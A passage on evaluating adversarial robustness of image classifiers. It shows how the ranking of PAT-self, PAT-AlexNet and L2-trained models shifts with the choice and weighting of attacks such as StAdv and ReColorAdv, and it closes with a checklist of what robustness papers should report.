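The published numbers are enough to test whether the ranking depends on the choice of attacks. There are 31 ways to average one or more of the five attacks, and PAT-self leads the other two models in 20 of them: all 16 that include StAdv and four of the eight that include ReColorAdv but not StAdv. It leads in none of the seven that include neither. Giving StAdv and ReColorAdv less weight can also change the ranking. PAT-AlexNet would lead if each counted less than about half as much as each of the other attacks.

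The rank correlation across all models can be high even when the best models change order. Laidlaw and colleagues tested nine models on ImageNet-100. Dropping the StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks gives a ranking that has a correlation of 0.93 with the original, because the weak models stay near the bottom. For the three best models alone, the correlation is −0.87. A paper should therefore report the correlation among the best models as well as the one for the whole table.

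One badly chosen budget can distort union accuracy even more, because union accuracy can't exceed a model's lowest accuracy on any single attack. For L2 training, that lowest accuracy is 22.8%, against StAdv, and the union accuracy is 12.3%, compared with 32.5% for PAT-self. A weaker StAdv attack would raise the upper limit for L2 training but not for PAT-self, whose lowest accuracy is against L2.

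### What a paper should report

- The unit of every budget, the pixel scale and the picture size, and whether the attack runs before or after the network standardizes its input.
- The search algorithm, number of steps, step size, restarts and goal for each attack, with a check that more steps change little. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, used 200 test steps for most attacks but 40 for PPGD and LPA.
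- The source of each budget, such as a human study, a computed distance, reference models or an earlier paper, and the target it was meant to match.
- Any human data behind the budgets, including the question, viewing time, false-alarm rate, number of people and pictures, and individual answers.
- The reference models' architecture, training data, training budgets and accuracy at every test budget.
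- Full curves of accuracy against budget for every defense and attack, including clean accuracy, with the numbers in a file.
- The ranking under at least one alternative calibration, the attacks on which the leading defenses cross, and how often the leader changes when the budgets vary within their uncertainty.
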